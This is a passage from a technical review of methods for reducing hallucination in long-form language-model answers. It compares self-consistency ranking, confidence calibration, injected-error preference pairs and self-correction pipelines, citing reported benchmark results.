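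FactTune-MC gained only 0.2 and 2.2 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, compared with 21.5 and 14.5 in the original paper. They think their small number of training prompts may be responsible. Their results are therefore better evidence for training the judge than for using a model's judgement instead of agreement among its samples.

### Agreement between whole answers

Both of these methods rely on GPT-3.5 to extract claims and write questions. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, ACPO, that doesn't use GPT-3.5. ACPO samples 30 answers to a prompt and treats each sentence as one fact. A small language model converts the sentences to vectors, and a clustering program groups sentences with similar meanings. A sentence adds one point to its answer's score if its cluster has at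 least two members, and subtracts one point otherwise. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair for DPO.

This approach takes 3.3 seconds per prompt, while extracting and checking claims with GPT-4 takes 1,376 seconds. It is crude, because two sentences that differ only in a birth year may end up in the same cluster. It works best on invented details that appear in a single sample. In a pair about the De Beers diamond monopoly, for example, the rejected answer included a made-up rival called Cut Stone.

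Chen and colleagues compared ACPO with FactAlign, which trains on a fact-checker's labels for individual claims. Both used 2,097 training prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. The table gives FActScore in per cent, with the average number of claims in brackets.

| Model and test | Untrained | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 79.8 (121.2) | 83.3 (119.9) | 82.1 (143.8) |
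| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 55.9 (61.0) | 57.1 (56.7) | 58.0 (68.0) |
| Phi-3-mini, LongFact | 78.0 (90.2) | 81.2 (113.8) | 84.6 (70.7) |
| Phi-3-mini, biographies | 41.7 (88.4) | 47.1 (100.9) | 51.8 (67.1) |

ACPO had higher precision than FactAlign in three of the four comparisons and led by 1.95 points on average, but its advantage is less clear when supported claims are counted. On LongFact, Phi-3 made roughly 60 supported claims per answer with ACPO and 92 with FactAlign. Llama-3 made more with ACPO, about 118 against 100, and also had a higher F1, 83.84 against 80.32. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to how consistent each was initially. Phi-3 produced three one-off clusters for every repeated one, so longer answers tended to lose points and the preferred answers were shorter.

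A model can become more self-consistent while becoming less accurate. After a second round of training, Phi-3's biographies became more consistent by ACPO's own score, which rose from 1.27 to 2.30, but their FActScore fell from 51.8 to 48.2. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the training prompts.

### Errors that the model is sure of

If every sampled biography contains the same error, that error can't be used to rank them, whether by confidence or with a fact-checker. If only some contain it, a fact-checker favours the biographies without the error, while a confidence score favours those with it, provided the error scores above the biography's average. Training with DPO on these confidence-based preferences then makes the error more common.

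Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat their errors. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's default answer was wrong and 15 further samples all agreed with it. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Checking whether samples agree therefore misses a larger share of larger models' errors.

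In four mid-sized models, a measure of agreement separated correct answers from inconsistent errors with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors, its AUROCs fell to 0.36 to 0.54, near or below chance. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on these errors, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75, which is a reason to prefer a judge like Self-Eval-SKT to counting matching answers.

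A second model could help too. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

A model can give a confident wrong answer to a question it is able to answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions that models answered correctly when asked directly but got wrong when the prompt changed. The models gave 9% to 43% of these wrong answers with high certainty, depending on the model and setting.

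Newer models also repeat their errors. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek got nine wrong and repeated four of those errors in all three further samples, while Claude got eight wrong and repeated two.

Reasoning before answering may make the problem worse. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. With reasoning on, wrong answers were rarer, but they matched more often in all ten comparisons. On one set of maths problems, the rate for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Althoubi tested only maths and multiple-choice questions, and the effect on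 long factual answers is unknown.

### Do current models know what they know?

A model can also state its confidence as a number, but whether this works better than measuring agreement between samples evidently depends on the model. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence was a much better guide than agreement, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and 0.79. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports the opposite for a model that runs on the user's own device. That model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and was no better than guessing at picking out errors, while agreement between five samples worked better.

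A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues used differently phrased prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, 4% to 9% of the scores crossed a threshold of 0.8.

For long answers, there is less evidence, and it is less encouraging. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in each claim. Its confidence averaged 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for claims that Wikipedia contradicted. Only five claims were contradicted, too few for a precise estimate, but one of them had a confidence of at least 0.90.

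In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) tested an older and smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on more material. Before training, its claim-level confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 on biographies, 0.59 on LongFact and 0.54 on FactBench, another set of open-ended prompts. If other small models show a similar pattern, it would help explain why confidence pairs did better on biographies than on medical questions.

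Confidence scores are also less reliable on questions with false premises. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) combines agreement with self-checking, which made its scores more reliable on ordinary factual questions, but they still failed on false-premise questions.

### Training the confidence itself

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a confidence of 0.7 are true. Recent methods train for this directly. Liu and Wang have their model list its claims, with a confidence for each, before it writes the final answer. They then build DPO pairs in which both versions make the same claims but with different confidences. VeriScore checks the claims, and a larger model rewrites the confidences and the reasoning behind them. If the model gives "Tarvas died in Stockholm" a confidence of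 0.9 and the claim fails the check, that version is rejected, and the chosen version repeats the claim with a confidence near zero.

A separate stage of online reinforcement learning then rewards accurate claims, without changing how the model assigns confidence. Liu and Wang keep the stages apart because a combined reward would let the model take the easy shortcut of writing more accurate claims and giving them all high confidence.

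The full procedure raised precision on biographies from 45.7% to 65.9%. Most of the improvement came in the DPO stage, where precision rose from 49.2% to 64.7% even though the paired answers made the same claims. The model may have learned to leave out claims it had just doubted in its reasoning. AUROC improved to 0.67 on both FactBench and LongFact but fell from 0.69 to 0.68 on biographies, so the model's precision on biographies rose without it getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

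*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses SFT instead of preference pairs. Its training examples mark each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, based on VeriScore's verdicts, and GPT-5 rewrites the final answer to keep only the reliable content. On biographies, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1@K from 48.18 to 61.10, compared with 54.99 for online reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward. Training on the same rewritten answers without the reliability marks gave 55.70, so the marks contributed about five points.

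When Luo and colleagues changed some marks from unreliable to reliable, the answers grew longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. The model was therefore using the marks to decide what to include. But VeriScore both labelled the training data and graded the tests, so part of the gain may be specific to that scorer.

Both methods still depend on a fact-checker to teach the model when to be confident. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly verifies the base model's knowledge before online training, then rewards answers that are consistent with it, so the training itself doesn't require searching for evidence.

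## How do pairs with deliberately inserted errors work?

Injected-error pairs need neither a fact-checker nor the model's own confidence, because the worse answer is known from the start. They are cheap and easy to make for new subjects, but there is less evidence that they improve long answers than there is for verified pairs. In one dataset, most of the inserted errors are not false statements.

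### The recipe

For the biography of Elin Tarvas, the steps would be:

1. Take a trusted answer, such as answer C, whose nine claims all have support.
2. Pick the details to change. A program that recognises names, places and dates can do this by rule, or a language model can choose.
3. Replace each detail with a false one of the same kind, such as "Riga" for "Tartu" and "1938" for "1931".
4. Check that the new details are both false and plausible.
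5. Use the original as the chosen answer and the copy as the rejected one, and train with DPO.

The check in step 4 is easy to neglect. Changing "botanist" to "bryologist", a scientist who studies mosses, would probably leave the sentence true, since Tarvas described three species of moss. Moving her doctorate to 1899 would make the sentence false, but the same text gives her birth year as 1902, so a model could reject that version without having learned anything about her.

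Inserting errors removes the need for a fact-checker. It can also give the two answers the same length and nearly the same wording, so that accuracy is the only difference left for the model to learn from.

Matched wording also makes the training signal more precise. Answer C and its damaged copy share the opening *p*, "Elin Tarvas was an Estonian botanist. She was born in". Any model gives those words the same probability in both answers, so they cancel in the DPO loss:

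$$\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi(\text{Tartu}\mid x,p)}{\pi(\text{Riga}\mid x,p)}+\log\frac{\pi(\text{rest of }y_c\mid x,p,\text{Tartu})}{\pi(\text{rest of }y_r\mid x,p,\text{Riga})}$$

The first term on the right trains the model on her birthplace. The second covers the rest of the text, which is the same in both answers except for the year of the doctorate. The shared words nearly cancel, but not exactly, because they follow different cities. In a verified pair, the answers may have few sentences in common, and DPO penalises the true sentences in the rejected one. Mask-DPO needs a label for every sentence to avoid this. Pairs with inserted errors avoid it if the editor leaves the true sentences unchanged.

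The trusted answer usually comes from a person or a stronger model. Lin et al. and Gu et al. both found that training a model on chosen answers more accurate than it could write unaided made the model less accurate. Inserting errors can also make the damaged copies choppier, vaguer or more florid than the originals, and the model can then learn to prefer the originals' style and ignore the facts.

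### Falsifying every claim

Lyu and colleagues' method, KnowTuning, falsifies every claim in the answer. The trusted answers come from Dolly, a set of general questions with answers written by people, and MedQuAD, which draws on US National Institutes of Health websites and here supplies explanations of medical terms. Each collection provided 4,000 questions for training and 200 for testing.

GPT-3.5 writes the false claims, and the examples in its prompt are crude. "Sandworms are huge" becomes "Sandworms are tiny", and "Apple trees are cultivated worldwide" becomes "Apple trees are only found in Antarctica". The instructions require as many false claims as true ones, but they don't require the false ones to be plausible.

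The two answers in each pair also differ obviously in style. The rejected answer is a series of claims joined end to end, while the chosen one is running prose, so a model could tell them apart by their rhythm.

Injected-error pairs are only one part of KnowTuning. Two other kinds of pair use the same chosen answer, but the rejected answer either lacks half the claims or has them in random order. Before DPO, the model is trained with SFT on the original answers and on extra questions about the claims it found least predictable. During DPO, a small SFT term keeps the chosen answers from losing probability.

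Lyu and colleagues compared the full method with SFT alone and with their own version of FactTune, which ranks candidate answers by checking claims against the trusted answer. The table gives the numbers of correct and incorrect claims per answer, with factual precision as a percentage in brackets.

| Model and questions | SFT | FactTune | KnowTuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, general | 7.77 / 1.85 (80.8) | 11.25 / 1.92 (85.4) | 14.40 / 2.36 (85.9) |
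| Llama-2-7B, medical | 16.11 / 1.73 (90.3) | 12.83 / 0.83 (93.9) | 18.04 / 0.98 (94.9) |
| Llama-2-13B, general | 9.96 / 2.21 (81.8) | 12.73 / 2.12 (85.7) | 15.44 / 2.20 (87.5) |
| Llama-2-13B, medical | 16.82 / 1.66 (91.0) | 13.02 / 1.01 (92.8) | 19.01 / 1.11 (94.5) |

KnowTuning's precision was only 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than FactTune's. The larger difference was in detail, with 21% to 46% more correct claims per answer and slightly more incorrect ones. Pairs that penalise missing claims would be expected to have this effect, so it can't be attributed to the inserted errors. GPT-3.5 both wrote the training pairs and graded these answers, but human judges agreed with the direction of the result. They rated KnowTuning's answers as more factual than FactTune's in 28% to 43% of cases and as less factual in 11% to 17%.

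To find out what each part of the method contributes, Lyu and colleagues removed the parts one at a time for the 7-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 compare each reduced version with the full method on the 200 general questions. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the reduced version was worse or better. The rest were ties.

| Part removed | Factuality: worse / better | Completeness: worse / better |
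|---|---|---|
| Injected-error pairs | 21.0 / 8.5 | 48.5 / 23.0 |
| Pairs with missing claims | 16.5 / 11.0 | 50.5 / 18.5 |
| Pairs with shuffled claims | 15.0 / 12.0 | 47.0 / 25.5 |
| Extra questions in SFT | 26.5 / 16.0 | 47.5 / 32.5 |

The injected-error pairs helped with factuality. Without them, 42 answers were less factual and 17 were more factual, a bigger net loss than from removing either of the other kinds of pair. But removing them damaged completeness twice as much as factuality, even though the false copies contained as many claims as the originals. A difference in style could explain this. In all three kinds of pair, the rejected answer is a string of short sentences and the chosen answer is full prose, which may push the model towards fuller answers.

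Building the training data for the general questions cost $8.45 with KnowTuning and $10.53 with FactTune. The saving was small because GPT-3.5 still had to split and rewrite every answer.

### Adding false variants to ordinary preference data

Chaduvula and colleagues use inserted errors to supplement an existing dataset. Their method, F-DPO, starts from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs for general chatbot training. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual (*h* = 0) or hallucinated (*h* = 1). Answers that are vague, unverifiable or missing critical facts also count as hallucinated.

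A language model then inserts errors into some of the factual answers. The labelling comes before this step, and no later stage checks that the altered answers are false. After balancing, the dataset has 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them only the rejected answer is hallucinated, in 15,000 both answers are factual, and in 10,000 both are hallucinated.

F-DPO makes two changes to ordinary DPO. The first is label flipping, which swaps the preferred and rejected answers if the original annotators preferred a hallucinated answer to a factual one. If both answers have the same factuality label, the original preference stands.

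The second change is a factuality margin. The ordinary DPO loss is −log σ(β*m*), where *m* is the difference between the two logarithms in the loss.

F-DPO subtracts a penalty λ from *m* whenever the two labels differ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big),\qquad \Delta h=h_r-h_c$$

After flipping, Δ*h* is 1 for pairs with a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one, and 0 for all others. The strength of each update is proportional to the pair's weight, σ(β(λΔ*h* − *m*)). Suppose β is 0.1 and λ is 100, the value used for the main results. At the start, *m* is 0, so an ordinary pair has a weight of 0.5 and a factuality pair has a weight of almost 1. When *m* reaches 50, an ordinary pair's weight is only 0.007, while a factuality pair's is still 0.993. The model therefore keeps learning from factuality pairs long after ordinary DPO would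 have nearly stopped.

The best-known result is for Qwen3-8B, whose hallucination rate fell from 0.424 to 0.084. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a single factuality score from 0 to 10, and answers below 5 counted as hallucinated. The prompts were held-out items from the same Skywork pipeline that supplied the training data. Chaduvula and colleagues also tested the model on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general instructions.

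| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, hallucination rate | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Skywork, factuality score | 5.26 | 6.14 | 7.90 |
| Skywork, helpfulness score | 4.76 | 5.92 | 7.07 |
| AlpacaEval, hallucination rate | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| AlpacaEval, factuality score | 8.48 | 8.47 | 8.33 |
| AlpacaEval, helpfulness score | 8.21 | 8.21 | 8.00 |

On AlpacaEval, the number of answers with hallucinations rose from about 14 to about 24. The untrained model's scores are also odd. It hallucinated in 42% of its answers to Skywork prompts but only 2% of its answers to AlpacaEval prompts, although both sets are general. Its helpfulness was just as uneven, so something other than a lack of knowledge was probably lowering its Skywork scores, and F-DPO may have fixed that. Compared with the untrained models, F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate for six of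 the seven models on Skywork prompts, but for only four on AlpacaEval.

The factuality scores from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, reflected more than accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help breaking a government agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini gave the model that complied a factuality score of 1, on the grounds that the answer promoted illegal actions, and gave the model that refused a 9. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8 on a sample of outputs, but it had also labelled the training data, so any quirks in its judgement would affect both the training data and the evaluation.

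These results also provide little evidence about long answers. Chaduvula and colleagues do not report answer lengths or count claims. Their printed sample answers are at most about 100 words long, and some break off mid-sentence. A biography with one false claim in ten could easily score 8 and count as free of hallucination.

It is also unclear how much the inserted errors contributed, because none of the experiments left out the synthetic variants. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary DPO had a hallucination rate of 0.302. Adding label flipping alone reduced it to 0.280, adding the margin alone reduced it to 0.150, and adding both reduced it to 0.084.

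On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. Multiple-choice questions suit this method because it trains a model to prefer one given text to another. But the answers the model wrote itself became slightly less similar to the reference answers.

### Which edits work

Few experiments compare one kind of inserted error with another. The clearest is in *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), which trained small models to summarise news articles. Summaries are a simpler case than biographies, because the article is in the prompt and a claim counts as faithful if the article supports it.

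Two kinds of edit insert errors into the reference summaries. Entity replacement uses the program spaCy to find names, places, dates and numbers, then a language model to give each a "close but different value". Added context uses Llama-3.1-8B to paraphrase one or more sentences and add details that are not in the article. Such a detail is an error in a summary even if it is true, but it might be correct in a biography, so this edit would need a fact-checker there.

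The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on different mixtures and measured faithfulness, the share of a summary's statements that the article supports, as judged by GPT-4o. Without inserted errors, the score was 0.73. Swapping entity names alone, the simplest version of the recipe, did not help, with a score of 0.71. Also adding context to a single sentence raised the score to 0.77, but rewriting half or more of the summary this way lowered it to 0.71. Lakara and colleagues explain that uncontrolled edits can teach the model the style of the chosen summaries instead of faithfulness.

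They also tried giving the model three damaged copies of each summary instead of one. All three versions of this scored lower, at 0.73 or 0.74. The differences are small, and the 0.77 has a standard deviation of 0.04, so the ranking of the mixtures is suggestive at best.

The benefit also disappeared as the models grew:

| Qwen2.5 model | Untrained | SFT | DPO with inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
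| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

This is partly because the larger models had little left to gain. Lakara and colleagues applied the same measure to summaries that human annotators had found free of hallucinations, and these averaged 0.97. The 7-billion-parameter model had reached 0.96 with SFT alone. The 3-billion-parameter model, at 0.93, still had some room to improve, but DPO added nothing there either. All of these gains came on a task where the model is given the evidence, whereas for biographies it would have to rely on what it learned in training.

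### When the inserted errors are omissions

*Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2023) trained models to write discharge instructions from hospital notes. The trusted answers were the real instructions in MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised patient records. ChatGPT listed edits to each one and then applied them. Each edit either added material from the notes that the patient did not need or left out something important, so the "inserted errors" were not necessarily false claims.

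In one pair, the patient had bleeding ulcers after a gastric bypass. The rejected version of his instructions leaves out the daily multivitamin, the order to stay on a restricted diet, and the advice not to chew gum or drink through a straw. It adds no false statements, so by the definition of factual precision used for biographies it is as accurate as the original, and training on the pair teaches the model to be complete.

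This pair isn't matched for length either. The prompt allowed at most five extra words but set no lower limit, and the text shrank from about 90 words to about 50. A model trained on such pairs could simply learn to write longer answers.

The labels are also less certain than the recipe implies. When two medical students reviewed the edits, they classed about 39% as harmful omissions and about 60% as harmless. Their agreement was modest (kappa 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they disagreed most often about edits that drew on the hospital notes. If an editing model can't reliably make a text worse, step 4 of the recipe is necessary after all, and in medicine it requires an expert.

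Mishra and colleagues used 5,000 examples for training and 128 for testing. GPT-4 rated Llama-2-7B's factuality 6.65 out of 10 after DPO, compared with 6.35 after SFT. The overlap between the model's medical terms and those in the real instructions rose from 20.2 to 22.1 on a scale of 100. GPT-2, a much smaller model, improved by similar amounts, and the medical students ranked the DPO version of each model above its SFT version. But GPT-4 was told to look for missing facts as well as incorrect ones, and more complete instructions also raise the overlap score, so the gains may reflect fuller instructions rather than fewer false statements.

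### True and false claims without preference pairs

False statements can also be useful in training without serving as rejected answers. In *Truth in Contrast* (October 2026), Srey, Lucas and colleagues trained models on short true and false statements, without DPO or preference pairs, and then tested one of the models on biographies.

They begin with a way of measuring how true a claim *y* seems to a model. They place the claim after a phrase such as "The following statement is factually true:" and record its probability, *q*₁. They do the same with "false" in place of "true" to get *q*₀. The difference is the model's evidence for the claim:

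$$\hat{E}(y)=\log q_1(y)-\log q_0(y)$$

They divide this by the claim's length and average the result over five wordings. Across the models they tested, the measure separated true from false statements fairly well in English (average AUROC 0.78) but poorly in Hindi (0.58).

The training tries to bring the Hindi scores closer to the English ones. Each Hindi statement has an English translation, and the loss is the squared difference between their scores:

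$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat{E}_\phi\big(y_i^{\text{Hindi}}\big)-\hat{E}\big(y_i^{\text{English}}\big)\Big]^2$$

Training changes only the weights φ behind the first term, and the English score comes from a frozen copy of the model. The loss doesn't use the labels "true" and "false", so if the model is wrong about a statement in English, it learns the same mistake in Hindi.

Qwen3.5-4B's AUROC on new Hindi statements rose from 0.57 to 0.71. The researchers then had the model write biographies of 50 people, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged each claim.

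| Biographies by Qwen3.5-4B | Precision | Claims | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, before | 27.5% | 11.7 | 3.2 |
| Hindi, after | 32.9% | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| English, before | 41.3% | 12.7 | 5.3 |
| English, after | 42.3% | 11.7 | 4.9 |

In Hindi, the model made fewer claims but got more of them right. In English, precision rose by only one point and the number of correct claims fell, which isn't a clear improvement in a test of 50 biographies. Srey and colleagues also tried a cruder loss that matches *q*₁ and *q*₀ separately instead of their difference. It raised Hindi precision almost as much, to 32.4%, but lowered the number of correct claims from 3.2 to 2.7. Most of the precision gain therefore didn't depend on isolating the evidence for truth, though the extra correct claims may have.

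## Does correcting the model's own answer make a better chosen response?

Correcting a model's answer produces a pair with similar wording, as inserting errors does, but the errors in the rejected answer are the model's own. In the best comparison on biographies, corrected pairs did slightly worse than pairs ranked by fact-checking, and a mixture of the two did better than either. The main risk is that a correction can add a fact the model has barely learned.

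If an editor repairs only the three unsupported claims in answer A, the biography of Elin Tarvas, those repairs are almost all that DPO can learn from. The pairs that researchers have trained on usually differ in other ways too.

### EVER: checking each sentence as the model writes it

Kang and colleagues designed EVER mainly to correct a text during writing, because one early mistake can lead the model into others. They turned to training afterwards. One of their examples is a sentence about the gymnast Shin Jea-hwan, which claims that a family of travelling circus performers raised him. EVER handles such a sentence as follows:

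1. The model writes the sentence.
2. It picks out details that could be wrong, such as dates, jobs and places, and turns each into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is Shin Jea-hwan an artistic gymnast?"
3. It answers each question with "true", "false" or "not enough information", either unaided or using Google search results.
4. It corrects false details. If there is not enough information about a detail, it rewrites the whole sentence.
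5. It checks the new sentence, marks it "not sure" if some details still lack evidence, and goes on to the next one.

Without any training, this loop raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's FActScore on 183 biographies from 36.8 to 46.7 when the model checked itself, and to 76.9 when it used search results. But the loop is slow. With GPT-3.5, the search version took an average of 142 seconds per biography. Training on the corrected texts could give the model some of this improvement without the delay.

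EVER also changes sentences that contain no error. Kang and colleagues examined 300 details marked "not enough information". The evidence didn't mention the point in 65% of cases and supported a conclusion only by inference in 15%. Another 9% were matters of opinion, and the remaining 11% were mistakes by the checker.

In the training experiment, the rejected answers were 20 other randomly sampled biographies of the same person. These share little wording with the chosen text, so the experiment doesn't test pairing a corrected answer with its uncorrected original.

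| Chosen answers used to train Llama-2-7B-Chat | FActScore |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.8 |
| Own samples, ranked by fact-checking (FactTune-FS) | 45.4 |
| Corrected without search | 47.3 |
| Written with retrieved passages, not corrected | 50.2 |
| Corrected with search | 52.8 |
| Written with retrieved passages, then corrected | 53.9 |

Correction beat ranking by 2 to 7 points when the model started from its own unaided draft. The fourth row is surprising, though, because chosen answers of that kind made the model worse in Lin and colleagues' pilot study.

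One possible explanation is that EVER's test included people from its training data. Xie and colleagues report that EVER used the same prompts for training and testing, in which case the model could have memorised the retrieved facts. The numbers in the EVER paper make this uncertain, because 10,000 pairs at 20 per person would require 500 people, and the test had only 183. Either way, the method needed a test on people who were clearly not in its training data.

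### FENCE: correct, delete and continue

Xie and colleagues ran such a test, with 400 people for training and 100 others for testing. Their method is named after its fact-checker, FENCE, a version of Llama-3-8B that labels a claim as supported, contradictory or unverified and writes a short explanation. They trained FENCE on public collections of human judgements. Llama-3-70B wrote the training explanations, and the researchers kept only those whose label matched the human one.

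FENCE gets its evidence from Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph. On a benchmark that combines ten sets of human-labelled claims, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) was 74.7%, up from 66.4% for the untrained model and close to GPT-4's 75.3%. That is good for a small model, but FENCE still mislabels many claims, so some of the "corrections" probably change true statements.

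The procedure for making training data is:

1. The model writes five biographies of a person, one passage at a time. Llama-3-70B splits each passage into claims.
2. FENCE checks every claim against the evidence.
3. For each claim that fails, the researchers ask the model "Is this claim factual?" without showing it any evidence. It can answer "true", "false" or "unknown".
4. If it answers "unknown", it has to delete the claim. Otherwise it corrects the claim using FENCE's explanation.
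5. The model continues from the revised text, and the loop starts again with the next passage. It revises at most three claims in each of the first three passages.

In the paper's example, a draft calls the American football executive Ted Thompson a coach and gives his date of birth as April 17, 1953. The evidence shows that he was a player and executive, born on January 17. The revised version corrects his job but leaves out his birth date, even though the evidence included it.

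The question in step 3 is an imperfect test of what the model has learned, because it asks about the false claim rather than its replacement. If the model assigns high probability to the false claim that Tarvas died in Stockholm, it will answer "true", and the procedure will then put "Uppsala" into the text whether or not the model has learned that fact. Confident errors are therefore the most likely to bring in an unfamiliar fact.

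FENCE then scores all ten texts, the five originals and the five revisions, by the share of their claims that the evidence supports. SFT uses the three best. For DPO, the chosen answer is one of those three and the rejected answer is any text with a lower score, which gives

$$\binom{10}{2}-\binom{7}{2}=45-21=24$$

pairs per person. Some of these match a draft with its own revision, but others match a revision with a different draft, or two revisions with each other. The method is therefore a mixture of correction and ranking.

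### Correction and ranking with the same fact-checker

To separate the two, Xie and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-3-8B in several ways, always with FENCE as the fact-checker. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per biography.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.83 | 17.16 | 50.96% |
| SFT on the best sample | 21.19 | 16.47 | 56.26% |
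| Correction alone (as in EVER) | 20.68 | 14.42 | 58.91% |
| Ranking alone (as in FactTune-FS) | 20.07 | 12.89 | 60.89% |
| Correction and ranking | 20.03 | 11.09 | 64.37% |
| Correction and ranking, with little-known facts deleted | 20.40 | 10.79 | 65.41% |

Ranking alone beat correction alone by two points, the reverse of the order in the EVER paper. Combining them scored 3.5 points higher than ranking alone. All the trained models made 20 or 21 correct claims per biography, so they differed mainly in their number of errors. The full method made 37% fewer errors than the untrained model and two or three more correct claims.

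The methods share a fact-checker, but the comparison still isn't completely even. Correction alone pairs one corrected biography with each of five samples, which makes five pairs per person. Ranking alone makes ten, and the full method makes 24. Some of the full method's advantage could come from having more pairs, or from picking the best of ten texts instead of the best of five. Correction alone also has no scoring step, so a revision that makes the text worse can still become the chosen answer.

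Ranking also beat correction when an untuned model did the fact-checking, by 58.45 to 57.18 with Llama-3 and by 46.60 to 42.66 with Llama-2-7B. In the paper's headline result, the full method beat FactTune-FS by seven points, but about 2.4 of those points came from using a better fact-checker.

Deleting little-known facts instead of correcting them added only one point. Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with one, three and five chosen texts per person, and deletion helped each time, by 0.8 to 1.3 points. These gains are small for a test of 100 people.

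Each further round of the correction loop made the chosen texts more accurate, but the trained model's precision on new people levelled off after the third round. Xie and colleagues conclude that cleaner training data doesn't always make a model more accurate.

After training, the model wrote less about obscure people and more about famous ones. It also refused more often to write about obscure people. Precision rose in every popularity group, but some of that improvement may come from declining the hardest requests. Amatya and colleagues' retest of factuality methods did not include EVER or FENCE, so these results have no independent check.

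### Why a true but unfamiliar fact can do harm

The case for deleting facts rests on experiments with short questions. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first measured what Google's PaLM 2-S already knew. They gave it each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. For each set they recorded its default answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts:

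- Highly known: the default answer is always correct.
- Maybe known: the default answer is sometimes correct.
- Weakly known: the default answer is never correct, but a random sample sometimes is.
- Unknown: no answer is ever correct.

They trained separate copies of the model on facts from each group, with the same number of examples, and tested them on new questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first for training that stopped at the best point and then for training that continued until the model had learned every example.

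| Training facts | All questions, early stop | All questions, long training | Highly known questions, long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

The last column is the most worrying. After long training on true but unknown facts, the model got nearly half the questions wrong that it had previously answered reliably. The model learned unknown facts slowly, and most of the damage came only once it had learned them. A simple linear formula fitted the results well (*R*² = 0.86):

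$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *u* is the same share for unknown facts. If the model has learned every fact in its training set, the formula predicts 44.2% accuracy when all the facts are known and 28.6% when all are unknown.

Corrected pairs are especially prone to this problem, because a correction always concerns something the model got wrong. The model got Tarvas's place of death right in only five of 20 attempts, so that fact would probably count as weakly known, and a correction would put it in the chosen answer. Keeping only the facts the model knows best may also be a mistake, since the "maybe known" group gave the best results in the table.

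Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, a different team from EVER's, offer an explanation. When a model has no useful knowledge about a training example, it can still lower its loss by guessing the kind of answer that such examples tend to have. The best guess ignores the question:

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

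where *s_i* is the training target for example *i* and *P* is a single distribution of answers used for all of them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on the same guess when a user asked about something unfamiliar.

To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions in which the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's answers drifted towards B and C. In a trivia test, they labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model learned to give that reply mostly to unfamiliar questions. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model gave that reply equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

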